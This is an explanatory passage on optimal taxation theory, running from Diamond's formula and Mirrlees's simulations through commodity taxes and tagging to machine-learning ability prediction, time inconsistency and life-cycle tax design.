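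If the elasticity is 0.5, the people above n have an average weight of 0.4 and the shape factor is 1/3, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6. The marginal rate is then 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. With an elasticity of 0.25 it would be 50%.

The shape factor depends heavily on the distribution of ability. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve, and the spread is the standard deviation of that logarithm.

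| Position in the ability distribution | Shape factor, lognormal with spread 0.39 | Shape factor, lognormal with spread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.00 | 5.13 |
| Median | 0.49 | 1.25 |
| 90th percentile | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 99th percentile | 0.15 | 0.38 |

In both columns the factor falls towards zero as n rises, which lowers the rates on high incomes. For a Pareto distribution, which has a thicker upper tail, the factor stays constant. Diamond examined when marginal rates would follow a U shape, falling around the most common level of skill and rising again at high incomes. But when Dahan and Strawczynski (2000), in *Optimal Income Taxation*, replaced Diamond's linear utility of consumption with a logarithmic one, which brings income effects back in, the rates at high incomes fell in their simulations.

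The formula is related to Ramsey's rule. Scheuer and Werning (2018), in *Mirrlees meets Diamond-Mirrlees*, derived it from the theory of commodity taxes that Diamond and Mirrlees had published in 1971. In Mirrlees's model the relevant cross-price elasticities are zero, so a version of the inverse-elasticity rule holds. An income tax therefore avoids the thousands of cross-effects that make Ramsey's rule hard to use. But the formula depends on n, which nobody can observe, so Saez later rewrote it in terms of incomes.

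### Mirrlees's own numbers

Mirrlees's equations showed that marginal rates should lie between zero and 100%, and that there will usually be some people who "ought to work only if they enjoy it". He did not expect them to give general answers about which incomes should face the highest rates. For more specific results he needed numerical examples, which P. G. Hare and J. R. Broome computed.

The examples use the utility function log c + log(1 − l), where 1 is the most anyone can work. Ability is lognormal. Most calculations use a spread of 0.39, which Mirrlees took from figures on employment incomes in various countries. One uses a spread of 1 for comparison. The planner is either a utilitarian or somewhat more egalitarian.

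| Spread of ability | Objective | Highest marginal rate shown | Lowest marginal rate shown | Share who do not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Utilitarian | 26% | 16% | almost none |
| 0.39 | More egalitarian | 39% | 21% | almost none |
| 1 | More egalitarian | 60% | 49% | 27% |

The rows also differ slightly in how much revenue the government needs. Across the cases with the smaller spread, marginal rates ranged from 15% to 39%. They peaked at a low income and then fell steadily, but slowly enough that the schedules were close to straight lines. Mirrlees guessed that a government would lose little by using a flat rate with an equal payment to everyone, which is easier to run.

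These taxes left a lot of inequality. In the utilitarian case, someone at the 99th percentile of ability earned about five times as much as someone at the 10th percentile and consumed nearly four times as much. A utilitarian planner who could observe ability would have given them the same consumption.

Mirrlees had expected a rigorous utilitarian analysis to provide an argument for high tax rates, but wrote that it "has not done so." He had also expected a more generous minimum income. He concluded that an income tax does much less to reduce inequality than people had often supposed.

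That conclusion depends on Mirrlees's assumptions. His utility function implies a compensated elasticity of about 0.6 for a person of median ability in the utilitarian case, and a lower elasticity would have raised the rates. At the top, the assumed lognormal distribution of ability matters at least as much. It makes the best marginal rate eventually fall to zero as ability rises, though very slowly. With a Pareto tail instead, Mirrlees expected the rate on very high incomes to approach 60% for one set of values, which he called "perhaps not completely unrealistic". He knew that high earnings follow a Pareto curve, but thought that ability itself might be closer to lognormal.

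Since income was such a poor guide to ability, Mirrlees looked for additional information. If the tax could depend on hours as well as earnings, the planner could divide earnings by hours to find the hourly wage, and so reach the first best. He admitted that this would not be fully practicable. He also suggested IQ tests, reasoning that people might care too much about a high score to fake a low one.

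### A rate of zero at the very top

In the two-type example, the highest earner faces a marginal rate of zero. Efraim Sadka in 1976 and Jesus Seade in 1977 showed that this holds much more generally, as long as ability has an upper limit.

Suppose the highest income in the country is £10 million and the marginal rate there is 40%. If the planner abolishes the tax on income above £10 million, the top earner still pays as much as before on the first £10 million, and may decide to earn more. She is better off and the government loses nothing, so the 40% rate cannot have been optimal. With a rate of 20% above £10 million, the government would gain some revenue. In Diamond's formula, the shape factor is zero at the top because nobody above the top earner is there to pay more tax.

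This result is nearly useless as practical advice. Mankiw and colleagues point out that it strictly applies only to the highest earner, and that even the second-highest may face a high rate. In the earlier example with a marginal rate of 37.5%, suppose ability follows a Pareto curve that stops at some maximum. Someone with half the maximum ability should still face a rate of about 34%, and someone with 90% of it a rate of 14%. A planner also can't know in advance what the highest income will be, and if the rate drops to zero at too low an income, the government loses revenue from everyone above that point.

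It may be more sensible to assume that the distribution has no upper limit, in which case there is no top earner and the argument that depends on one doesn't apply. Cuff and Marchand found that, for preferences that are linear in leisure, the whole pattern of marginal rates depends critically on whether the skill distribution has an upper limit. Matti Tuomala used a lognormal distribution in his early simulations and found falling marginal rates for almost everyone above the bottom tenth. Diamond and Saez preferred a Pareto tail and found reasons for rates to rise.

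One attraction of the argument for a zero rate is that it needs no welfare weights. Paradisi describes a general test of this kind that Iván Werning developed in 2007. A tax schedule is wasteful under any weights if the planner could lower taxes at some incomes, raise them at none, and still collect enough revenue. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the Pareto curve from the earlier example, now without an upper limit, a flat tax is wasteful in this sense at any rate above 50%. Given the elasticity and the distribution of ability, a program could therefore rule out some schedules before anyone had chosen an objective.

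### What a program would have to assume

Any software that solves Mirrlees's problem will also adopt his assumptions, the most demanding of which is that the planner knows the distribution of ability. Suppose a program designed the two-type schedule for a high type with productivity 2, but her true productivity is 1.9. She would prefer to earn 8/11, so both types would claim the transfer and nobody would pay for it. Having only two types exaggerates the danger, but some of Mirrlees's own rates more than doubled when he raised the spread of ability from 0.39 to 1. Piketty and Saez object more broadly that this approach tends to produce very complex taxes that are sensitive to the exact details of the model.

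A planner who knew the distribution of abilities perfectly might not want an income tax at all, as Thomas Piketty argued in 1993 in *Implementation of First-Best Allocations via Generalized Tax Schedules*. If the planner knows that exactly one of Ada and Ben is able, it can compare their answers. When both claim low ability, one of them must be lying, and the planner can give both a worse deal. Piketty showed that schemes like this can reach the first best. Bierbrauer replied that real people's abilities are closer to independent draws, so Ada and Ben might both be telling the truth. He proved that no scheme then beats an income tax under some further conditions, mainly on people's attitudes to risk, if the budget has to balance only on average. In a large population, that is almost the same as balancing exactly.

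The model also assumes that everyone has the same preferences. If Ben earns little because he likes fishing, the planner will mistake him for someone who cannot earn more. Mankiw and colleagues report that the case for redistribution is weaker in several studies that let tastes vary. *Optimal taxation with multiple incomes and types* (Spiritus, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to people with several kinds of income and several hidden traits, which requires stronger versions of the single-crossing condition.

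Mirrlees assumed that taxpayers decide how much to work by rational calculation. He warned that this "may well be seriously unrealistic", especially for high earners, who often work for reasons that have little to do with pay. He also assumed that taxpayers can find as much work as they want, so he did not want his result that nearly everyone should work applied to economies with unemployment.

Even people who try to choose well may stop at an option that isn't their best. In *Searchable Menus*, Yang and Dworczak (2026) treat a tax schedule as a menu and ask when a person can find the best option by taking small steps and stopping once a step no longer helps. If people differ only in ability, single crossing makes this search possible. If their tastes vary widely, the search works for everyone only when marginal rates never fall as income rises. Mirrlees's schedules and the two-type schedule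 violate that condition.

Suppose a taxpayer under the two-type schedule has to put in effort she values at 50p for every pound she earns. At an income of 8/11, earning slightly more would make her worse off, because the marginal rate jumps to 9/11. Further small increases don't look any better until her income passes 2. Yet at an income of 4 she would be better off by about 0.30 than at 8/11. Software that chose for her might find the higher income, although an AI agent can also make mistakes.

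Finally, the planner has to observe earnings without error. Mirrlees acknowledged that governments cannot do this for some of the self-employed or for work that people do for their own families, but he doubted that it mattered much. It matters a great deal in the two-type example. The incentive constraint stops the high type from working less, but not from earning 4 and reporting 8/11. If she did this undetected, she would collect the transfer of 0.67 instead of paying it, and her consumption would rise from 3.33 to 4.67.

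## From 1976: Which goods and personal traits to tax besides income

Ramsey's planner could tax only goods, and Mirrlees's planner could tax only income. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz let the planner tax both. They found that, under two conditions, a planner who can set an income tax of any shape gains nothing by taxing some goods more heavily than others.

One condition is that preferences are weakly separable between work and goods, so how people divide a given budget among goods doesn't depend on how much they work. Utility then has the form u(v(x₁, …, xₙ), l), where l is labour and v is the satisfaction people get from the goods they buy. The other condition is that v is the same for everyone. Two people with the same income after tax will then buy the same things, even if their abilities differ.

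The planner's problem was that Ada could earn as little as Ben and collect his transfer. A tax on some good would help if it cost her more than Ben when she did this. But under these conditions she would buy exactly what he buys, so the planner can learn nothing from her purchases that it doesn't already know from her income.

### Replacing a tax on clothes

Atkinson and Stiglitz assumed that the income tax was already the best possible. Guy Laroque published a shorter proof in 2005 that doesn't need this assumption, and *On the Undesirability of Commodity Taxation* (Kaplow 2004) gives a similar one. Both proofs show how to reform any combination of an income tax and unequal goods taxes so that everyone is better off.

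Suppose food and clothes each cost £1 a unit to supply, clothes carry a 44% tax, and satisfaction is the square root of food times clothes. Someone with £360 a week after income tax spends half of it on each. She buys 180 units of food and 125 of clothes, and pays £55 in clothes tax. Without that tax, 150 units of each would satisfy her equally well and cost £300. The planner can therefore abolish the clothes tax, raise her income tax by £60, and collect £5 more in total.

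The planner makes the same kind of adjustment at every income, so that each income z buys as much satisfaction V(z) as before. A person of productivity n who earns z gets u(V(z), z/n) under both the old and the new taxes, so nobody has a reason to work more or less.

Revenue always rises. Let pᵢ be the cost of supplying good i, tᵢ the old tax on it and xᵢ(z) what people with income z used to buy. T is the old income tax and T° the new one. If people could still afford their old purchases, they could do better than before by buying more of what had become relatively cheap. But the new income tax keeps their satisfaction constant, so they can't afford them:

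Σ pᵢxᵢ(z) > z − T°(z).

Under the old taxes their budget was Σ (pᵢ + tᵢ)xᵢ(z) = z − T(z). Putting the two together gives

T°(z) > T(z) + Σ tᵢxᵢ(z).

Everyone now pays more tax but is no worse off. The planner can return the extra revenue as an equal payment to all, which leaves everyone better off.

This undermines the usual defence of Britain's zero rate of VAT on food. Poor households spend a larger share of their money on food, but they would buy more of other things if they were richer. Compared with a 20% tax, the zero rate saves a household £10 a week if it spends £50 on food and £24 if it spends £120. If both conditions hold, the planner could tax food like everything else and help the first household more through the income tax.

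*Separability and public finance* (Gauthier and Laroque, 2009) extends the theorem to economies with more complicated production, as long as wages don't depend on what people buy. If buying more haircuts raised barbers' wages, for example, a planner might want to encourage haircuts.

### Goods that reveal ability

Both conditions can fail. People with more free time buy more fishing tackle, which violates separability, so Corlett and Hague's argument for taxing such goods more heavily applies. In 1991, Martin Browning and Costas Meghir rejected separability using data on household spending, and several later studies have also rejected it.

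Saez showed in 2002 that a small tax on a good raises welfare if abler people like the good more than others would at the same income. Gauthier and Laroque give an extreme example, in which the less productive of two people cares only for beer and the more productive only for wine. Each person's utility is the logarithm of consumption, minus labour. In the first best, the wine drinker does all the work and both consume equal amounts. With an income tax alone, she would stop working and claim the beer drinker's transfer. But if taxes make wine eight times as expensive as beer, that transfer buys her only an eighth as much wine as she gets by working. Quitting would raise her utility by 2 because she would avoid two units of labour, but lower it by log 8, or about 2.08, because she would have less wine. She therefore keeps working, and the planner reaches the first best without seeing anyone's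 ability.

Saez's result gives the direction of the tax but not its size. Ferey, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2021), in *Sufficient Statistics for Nonlinear Tax Systems with General Across-Income Heterogeneity*, derived a formula for the size and applied it to savings, which count as a good because they pay for consumption later. Suppose people on £60,000 save £3,000 a year more than people on £50,000, but a £10,000 raise would lead someone on £50,000 to save only £1,000 more. Of the 30p difference in saving per pound of income, 10p is the effect of having more money. The remaining 20p must come from other differences between the two groups, such as patience, inheritances or access to better investments. Call this remainder s_het. The marginal tax t on savings s, for people with income z, should satisfy

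t/(1 + t) = s_het × (1 − ḡ(z)) × (1 − H(z)) / (e × s × h(z)).

Here e is the elasticity of savings, H(z) is the share of people who earn less than z, h(z) is the density of incomes at z, and ḡ(z) is the average welfare weight of those who earn more, adjusted for income effects. The formula resembles Diamond's, except for s_het. When s_het is zero at every income, the tax is zero too, which is Atkinson and Stiglitz's result. As in Ramsey's rule, a higher elasticity means a lower tax.

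To estimate s_het for the United States, Ferey and colleagues compared savings across incomes with two measures of what people do with extra money. One came from Norwegian lottery winners, who spent close to 90% of their prizes within five years, and the other from a survey that asked Americans about a hypothetical $1,000 raise. With an elasticity of 1, the best tax on wealth at retirement was about zero for people earning less than $50,000 and rose to nearly 20% for those earning $200,000. These rates are far from settled. An earlier study by Mikhail Golosov and co-authors attributed less than 1% of the variation in savings to differences in patience between people of different ability. Ferey and colleagues suspect that the test score used in that study was too noisy a measure of ability, and point out that patience is only one of the differences that matter.

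The same subtraction can also show that a tax needs hardly any adjustment. Poorer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on petrol, gas, electricity and heating fuel, so many people think fairness requires a lower carbon tax. In *Do Distributional Concerns Justify Lower Environmental Taxes?*, Craig, Lloyd and Moore (2025) asked 1,448 people how they would spend a small permanent increase in income. The answers closely matched how spending on these fuels actually varies with income, so tastes explain little of the difference in fuel spending between rich and poor. The damage from emissions justified a tax of about 40 cents per dollar spent on the fuels, and distributional concerns lowered it by only 0.2 cents. This result assumes that people predicted their own spending correctly.

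*Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) finds that non-tax interventions in goods markets can also usefully supplement an income tax when people differ in both ability and tastes.

### Akerlof's tags

Some personal traits indicate earning ability more directly than purchases do. A tag is a trait used to set a person's tax or transfer, chosen because it is correlated with earning ability and hard to change. George Akerlof introduced the term in 1978, in an article reprinted as *The economics of “tagging” as applied to the optimal income tax* (2009). He compared tags with a negative income tax, which guarantees everyone a minimum income and withdraws it as they earn more. This is expensive because the guarantee covers people who don't need it.

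Suppose 20 out of every 100 people are unable to work. The other 80 would each earn £40,000 without taxes, and their elasticity is 0.5. The planner has to pay everyone the same grant unless it can verify who is unable to work, in which case it can pay the grant only to them.

| | Grant for everyone | Grant for the tagged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 36% | 8% |
| Earnings of each worker | £32,000 | £38,400 |
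| Worker's income after tax and grant | £29,700 | £35,300 |
| Grant to each person unable to work | £9,200 | £12,300 |

The people who can't work get a third more, and the tax rate falls by more than three quarters. Workers lose their grant but are still each about £660 better off after allowing for the extra effort.

The gain shrinks quickly if the tag is inaccurate. If officials fail to recognise five of the 20, those five get nothing under the second scheme. To guarantee them £9,200, the planner would have to pay it to every untagged person. If tagged people also got at least that much, the tax rate would have to return to at least 36%. The planner would probably instead pay everyone a smaller grant and give tagged people a supplement.

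Tags can also replace special taxes or subsidies on goods. Gauthier and Laroque show that a planner who can observe family size and adjust the income tax for it doesn't need to subsidise nappies, even though families with children spend more on them at any given income. Most rich countries do something like this. Mankiw and colleagues report that family benefits averaged 2.4% of GDP in 24 OECD countries in 2003, and that governments also have special support for disabled and elderly people.

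### A tax on being tall

By the same reasoning, governments should use many more tags. Taller people earn more on average, and height is easy to measure and almost impossible to change. *The Optimal Taxation of Height* (Mankiw and Weinzierl, 2009) uses American data on height and wages to calculate the taxes a utilitarian planner would set. A tall person earning $50,000 would pay $4,500 more tax than a short person with the same income.

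Mankiw and Weinzierl argue that either taxes should take more account of traits that predict wages or, if people reject a height tax, utilitarianism leaves out something that matters to their sense of justice. A utilitarian might answer that people would resent the tax, which lowers utility. This may well be true, but it doesn't explain why they would resent it.

One explanation is horizontal equity, the principle that people in like circumstances should pay the same tax. Mankiw and colleagues note that the phrase "like circumstances" is deliberately vague. The height tax violates the principle whether the phrase means equal incomes or equal ability, because it taxes a tall and a short person differently even when they match on either measure. But if the phrase means equal ability, an ordinary income tax violates the principle too, because two equally able people pay different amounts when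 one chooses to work less and go fishing.

Mankiw and colleagues also observe that governments mostly tag conditions that anyone might experience, such as disability, parenthood and old age. Supporting people in these conditions works like insurance, which a person might want before knowing whether they will need it. Tall adults already know their height, so they have no such reason to agree to a height tax.

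Weinzierl later combined the utilitarian objective with the principle that taxes should demand an equal sacrifice from everyone. In simulations, a planner who cared about both principles still redistributed a lot and used blindness as a tag, but rejected tags for gender, race and height. This matches American policy, although many other combinations of ethical objectives might match it too.

### Predicting what people could earn

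A tax authority could train a machine-learning model on school records, job histories, postcodes and phone data together to predict how much each person is able to earn. It could then charge each person a lump sum based on the prediction, and use a separate income tax schedule for each predicted group to deal with the differences that remain.

The possible gain depends on R², the share of the variation in ability that the model explains. If the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve, the spread of ability within each predicted group is √(1 − R²) times the spread in the whole population. The table starts from Mirrlees's spread of 0.39 and applies Diamond's formula to the median person in a group, with a labour supply elasticity of 0.5 and a redistributive factor of 0.4.

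| R² | Spread within a group | Shape factor at the group's median | Marginal tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 16% |

A model that explains half of the variance still leaves 71% of the standard deviation. The true rates would fall somewhat faster than in the table, because the planner also has less reason to redistribute within a group of similar people. Only a perfect prediction would bring the rate to zero and reach the first best.

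The model has to be trained on earnings, which depend on luck, effort and discrimination as well as ability. If employers underpay women, the model would underestimate women's ability, and the planner would cut their taxes. Some people would welcome that as compensation, but taxes would still differ by gender.

Deleting gender and race from the data does not solve this, since first names and postcodes can act as proxies for both. The planner could force the average prediction to be the same for every protected group, but this would make the predictions somewhat less accurate. Similar proxies cause problems when tax authorities use algorithms to choose whom to audit. But here a lower prediction means a lower tax, so the tax most harms people who earn little but belong to a group that usually earns a lot. A lawyer's son who works in a warehouse might owe a lump sum that he can't pay.

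Predictions also make unequal treatment harder to explain. Two neighbours who each earn £30,000 might pay different taxes because of a pattern in their phone records that no official could describe. Asking for consent would do little to protect their privacy. If people whose records suggest low ability agree to share them, the planner can infer that those who refuse probably have higher ability and tax them more, which would eventually force almost everyone to share.

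Many of the best predictors are things people choose. A medical degree is good evidence of earning ability, but a lump sum charged to everyone who has one is a tax on studying medicine. Gauthier and Laroque show that if education raises output equally for people of all abilities, the planner should tax only income, even when it can see how educated everyone is.

### When people change the data

Suppose the model finds that people who make fewer phone calls tend to earn less, and the tax authority cuts a person's annual bill by £2 for each call they give up. The first call is easy to give up, and each further one is 10p harder than the last, so each person will make 20 fewer calls. The authority loses £40 of tax per person. Each person gains that £40 but bears £20 of inconvenience, so £20 is deadweight loss, the same amount as the £2 tax on haircuts caused.

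A tag that people can change therefore has an elasticity, as goods and income do, and the planner has to treat it as a tax base. Height has an elasticity of almost zero, so the planner can use whatever information it contains. Phone calls also contain some information, but the planner should put less weight on them the more easily people can adjust them. Windows were adjustable too, because owners could brick them up.

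Changing the data also makes it less informative, because some people will be better at it than others. If everyone made 20 fewer calls, the authority could add 20 back. But when the reductions differ, it can't tell whether someone who makes few calls is poor or just good at changing the data.

An authority that expects manipulation can choose its weights accordingly. Suppose a signal is equal parts income and noise, so the most accurate weight on it is 0.5 when nobody manipulates it. Suppose people shift the signal in proportion to the weight, some much more than others. The numbers below are average squared errors, on a scale where 1 is the error from guessing the average income for everyone.

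| | Nobody manipulates | People manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule (weight 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rule that allows for manipulation (weight 0.29) | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The ordinary rule is useless once people know it. The cautious rule works slightly worse than the ordinary one when nobody manipulates the signal, but much better when people do.

Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested this idea in a field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers paid them to change particular habits, such as the number of calls they made, to find out how hard each habit was to change. They then built rules that predicted people's characteristics from phone use, and offered participants money if a rule put them in a certain category, such as high earners.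 Some rules came from ordinary machine learning, while others put less weight on habits that were easy to change. When participants knew how the rules worked, the second kind predicted better.

These robust rules fit worse when nobody manipulates the data, and the researchers needed a separate experiment to measure how hard manipulation is. A tax authority would need to repeat such measurements as phones and habits changed. People would also have far more to gain than in the experiment. If they could save thousands of pounds every year, they would have time to find better ways to manipulate the data, and accountants would sell advice on how to do it.

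People can manipulate their income too, which restores a reason to tax goods. In *Tax avoidance and commodity tax differentiation* (Casamatta and Cremer, 2025), when people can avoid taxes, the best system taxes goods as well as income, even if both of Atkinson and Stiglitz's conditions hold. Someone who hides half her income from the tax authority may still pay VAT when she spends it. If people divide their spending in the same way at every income, the best goods tax in this model has the same rate for everything, so avoidance alone is no reason to tax wine differently from beer.

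## From 1977: Promises about future rates and taxes on lifetime earnings

Ramsey's and Mirrlees's planners choose taxes once, and people respond once. Real governments can change taxes every year, and people decide how much to save or study partly by guessing future taxes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the best plan to announce may therefore not be the best plan to carry out later, even for a well-informed planner with good intentions. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

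One of their examples is a flood plain where houses would be worth less than the cost of protecting them. The government wants nobody to live there, so it announces that it won't build flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them may be better than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government has to build the defences.

### Taxing capital that already exists

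Stanley Fischer analysed the same problem for capital taxes in 1980. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives a related two-period example. People save in the first period and work in the second, when the government taxes both their capital and their wages.

Suppose people save £1 million for every percentage point of their capital they expect to keep, and earn £2 million for every percentage point of their wages they keep. The government needs £48 million. The benefit in the table is what people have left after tax, minus the cost to them of saving and working.

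| | Tax on capital | Tax on wages | Capital | Wages | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its promise | 20% | 20% | £80m | £160m | £96m |
| Government breaks a promise that people believed | 60% | 0% | £80m | £200m | £100m |
| Nobody believes the promise | 100% | 40% | £0 | £120m | £36m |

Before people save, both tax bases are equally elastic, so Ramsey's rule gives them the same rate. After people have saved, the tax can't change the amount of capital, so its elasticity is zero. The government can then raise all its revenue from capital and stop discouraging work, which makes people £4 million better off.

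But savers can work this out too. If they expect a 60% tax, they save only £40 million. The government needs £48 million, so it would take all the savings and tax wages as well. Savers foresee this and save nothing, so all £48 million has to come from wages.

The problem arises even when all households are identical, as Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*. Neither greed nor conflict between rich and poor causes it.

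### Should the tax on capital fall to zero?

Kenneth Judd in 1985 and Christophe Chamley in 1986 concluded that a government able to bind itself to future tax rates could tax capital at first, but should eventually lower the rate to zero.

One argument for this is that a tax on the return to savings compounds. If savings earn 5% a year and the government takes 30% of that, consumption ten years from now costs 15% more than it would without the tax, and consumption forty years from now costs 78% more. The tax therefore works like a set of taxes on goods, with higher rates on goods consumed later.

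Mankiw and colleagues give another argument, which applies to families that plan indefinitely far ahead. These families save until the after-tax return just compensates them for waiting. Suppose that return is 4%. If the government takes a third of the return, families let their capital run down until it earns 6% before tax. In a standard model where capital receives 30% of output and a tenth of it wears out each year, the capital stock ends up 17% smaller and wages 5.6% lower. The tax raises only 5.1% of the original wages, so workers who own no capital would be worse off in the long run even if they received all the revenue.

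This compares two end points and ignores the years in between. In *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (2020), Straub and Werning found that the zero result doesn't follow from Chamley's and Judd's own models. Judd's proof assumes that the economy settles into a steady state in which everyone has positive consumption. Whether it does depends on the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between years when the return on savings changes.

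If this elasticity is below 1, capitalists who expect a higher tax later save more now to protect their future consumption. The extra capital raises wages in the meantime. A planner who cares only about workers can exploit this by promising taxes that keep rising. If the elasticity is above 1, the promise of a high future tax reduces saving today, so the planner should promise falling taxes instead.

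In Straub and Werning's simulations of Judd's model, an elasticity of exactly 1 leads to an annual wealth tax of 5%, about half the return on capital. At 0.8, the wealth tax eventually reaches about 85%, although capital takes around 200 years to settle. Above 1, the tax goes to zero, but this can take centuries. They note that economists widely consider values below 1 more plausible. In Chamley's model, which caps the tax on capital, the best tax can stay at the cap forever if the elasticity is below 1 and government debt is high enough. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, traces Judd's result to an unstated assumption about how saving responds to taxes.

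The 85% rate is also a poor target, because by the time it applies, workers consume almost nothing. The planner has put earlier generations' consumption ahead of theirs. For elasticities near 1, the simulated tax moves towards 5% over the first 20 to 30 years, whatever happens later. A government planning for one generation could learn more from the rates in those decades than from the eventual rate.

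Straub and Werning point out that a planner who has promised rising capital taxes might later prefer to lower them, whereas the usual worry is that a planner will promise low capital taxes and later raise them.

### Hiding ability from a planner with a memory

Income taxes have a commitment problem too, as Kevin Roberts showed in 1984. In the earlier two-type population, the high type earns 4 and the low type earns 8/11 under the best schedule. After a year, the planner can tell them apart. If it uses that knowledge, it will charge the high type a lump sum of 4 the next year, which is everything she earns, and give the money to the low type.

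Suppose one high type among many earns 8/11 in the first year. She loses nothing that year, because the schedule makes her indifferent between the two incomes. In the second year, the planner mistakes her for a low type, so she earns 1, receives 4 and has a utility of 4.875, compared with −2 if she had revealed her ability. To persuade her to earn 4 in the first year, the planner would have to offer her another 6.875 of consumption, which is more than a high type and a low type together produce in a year. All the high types therefore hide their ability, and nobody funds the first year's transfer.

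Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the practice of raising a factory's quota whenever it produces more than its target. In the interview with Mirrlees's planner, people also won't answer truthfully if the planner can use their answers against them next year. The problem is smaller when ability changes a lot from year to year, because past earnings are then a poorer guide to current ability.

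### Insurance over a working life

Most people don't know at 25 what they will be able to earn at 50, so an income tax that takes more from those who turn out to do well is partly insurance. Economists study this insurance with dynamic Mirrlees models, in which each person's hidden ability changes over time. The planner can commit to a plan, and each year's tax can depend on everything the person has earned so far.

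The best plan must satisfy a condition on consumption called the inverse Euler equation. Let β be the weight a worker puts on next year's utility relative to this year's, and let R be what a pound saved today is worth next year. Suppose the planner raises the worker's utility this year by a small amount Δ and lowers it next year by Δ/β, however able she turns out to be. Her lifetime utility stays the same, and she has no new reason to imitate someone less able, because the cut is the same whatever she does. This assumes that her utility each year is her utility from consumption minus her disutility from work.

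A unit of utility costs the planner 1/u′(c) in consumption, where u′(c) is the value to the worker of a little more consumption. The change therefore costs Δ/u′(cₜ) this year and saves an average of (Δ/β) × E[1/u′(cₜ₊₁)] next year, which is worth 1/R times as much today. Under the best plan, the cost and the saving are equal:

1/u′(cₜ) = E[1/u′(cₜ₊₁)] / (βR).

With logarithmic utility, 1/u′(c) is c, so if βR is 1, consumption this year should equal average consumption next year. Suppose a worker will consume either £27,000 or £33,000 next year, with equal chances. The planner gives her £30,000 this year. She would like to save some of it, because on average an extra pound is worth 1% more to her next year. To stop her, the planner has to tax her savings and interest at 1%, which is about a fifth of the interest if the interest rate is 5%.

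The tax is useful because savings weaken the incentive to work. A worker with more savings could more easily choose to earn little next year and collect a transfer meant for someone less able. Atkinson and Stiglitz's theorem doesn't rule out this tax, even though preferences here are separable, because people save before they know their future ability.

Farhi and Werning (2013), in *Insurance and Taxation over the Life Cycle*, derived a matching formula for the marginal tax rate on earnings, τ. With logarithmic utility and βR = 1, it is

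E[τₜ/(1 − τₜ) × cₜ/cₜ₋₁] = ρ × τₜ₋₁/(1 − τₜ₋₁) + (1 + 1/e) × Cov(log nₜ, cₜ/cₜ₋₁).

Here n is ability, ρ is the share of last year's differences in ability that persists, and e is the elasticity of labour supply. The tax starts from last year's level, and the planner adds more insurance when changes in ability cause larger changes in consumption. The factor 1 + 1/e also appears in Diamond's formula.

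Farhi and Werning then simulated a million people who work for 40 years and are retired for 20. On average, the best marginal tax on earnings rose from zero at the start of working life to 37% at retirement, while the tax on interest fell from 12% to zero. They compared this full plan with two simpler systems of flat rates. The table gives the gain from each over having no taxes, as a share of lifetime consumption.

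| | Low earnings risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes that depend on all past earnings | 0.86% | 1.56% | 3.43% |
| Flat rates that change with age | 0.71% | 1.47% | 3.30% |
| Flat rates that are the same at every age | 0.54% | 1.14% | 2.71% |

In the medium-risk case, which Farhi and Werning focus on, the age-dependent rates achieve about 95% of the possible gain. Farhi and Werning took the average rate at each age from the full plan, without optimising these rates further. A single flat rate of about 22% on earnings, with almost no tax on interest, achieves 73%. They don't know how robust the result is, and with low risk the age-dependent rates achieve only 83%. The simulation starts everyone with the same ability, so it measures the value of insurance but not of redistribution between people who start life with different prospects.

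Few governments vary taxes much by age. Mankiw and colleagues mention that Singapore, Australia and the United States reduce taxes for people over 55 or 65, whereas Farhi and Werning's rates are highest just before retirement. Taxing by age avoids one objection to taxing by height, since most people pass through every age.

### What lifetime records would add

A phone could store the lifetime earnings of 30 million people. Forty annual incomes for each person come to 1.2 billion numbers, or about 10 gigabytes.

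Taxpayers would find a tax based on those records much harder to deal with. Suppose a 30-year-old is deciding whether to work an extra shift. Under the full plan, the extra income could change her tax in every remaining year of her career, by amounts that depend on what she earns in those years. If she can't work this out, she can't respond to the incentives the planner designed. With age-dependent flat rates, the government could print a table of 40 tax rates on earnings, and she would need only the one for her age to see what the shift pays after tax.

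The records would also make the ratchet effect worse. A planner with 20 years of someone's earnings can estimate her ability well, and she has reason to worry about how it will use the estimate. A tax office that uses age-dependent rates needs only her date of birth and this year's income, so it could delete the older records. In Farhi and Werning's main case, ignoring past earnings costs 0.09% of lifetime consumption. A promise not to use past earnings would be more believable if the records were deleted and no bank or pension office kept a copy that the government could demand.

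### Can code keep a promise?

Writing a tax rule in code doesn't commit the government to it. A program applies the same rule every time, which can stop an official from making exceptions, but the government can still change the program. In the capital example, raising the rate from 20% to 60% after people have saved gains the government £4 million, and typing the new number takes almost no effort. Savers are protected only if something else prevents the change, such as a requirement that parliament approve new rates.

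A program could break the promise without anyone editing it. If it is written to choose whichever rates are best from now on, it will pick 60% as soon as the capital exists, because the government fixed only the program's objective and not the rate, which savers needed it to fix.

Kydland and Prescott simulated a planner who repeatedly made this kind of calculation for an investment tax credit. In each round, the planner estimated how firms invested and chose the credit that would be best if they kept investing that way. Firms then changed their behaviour, and the planner estimated it again. In one case, the economy improved for two rounds and then deteriorated until it was clearly worse than if the planner had never varied the credit. In another, the fluctuations grew with every round. Algorithms that revise tax rates from data could have the same problem.

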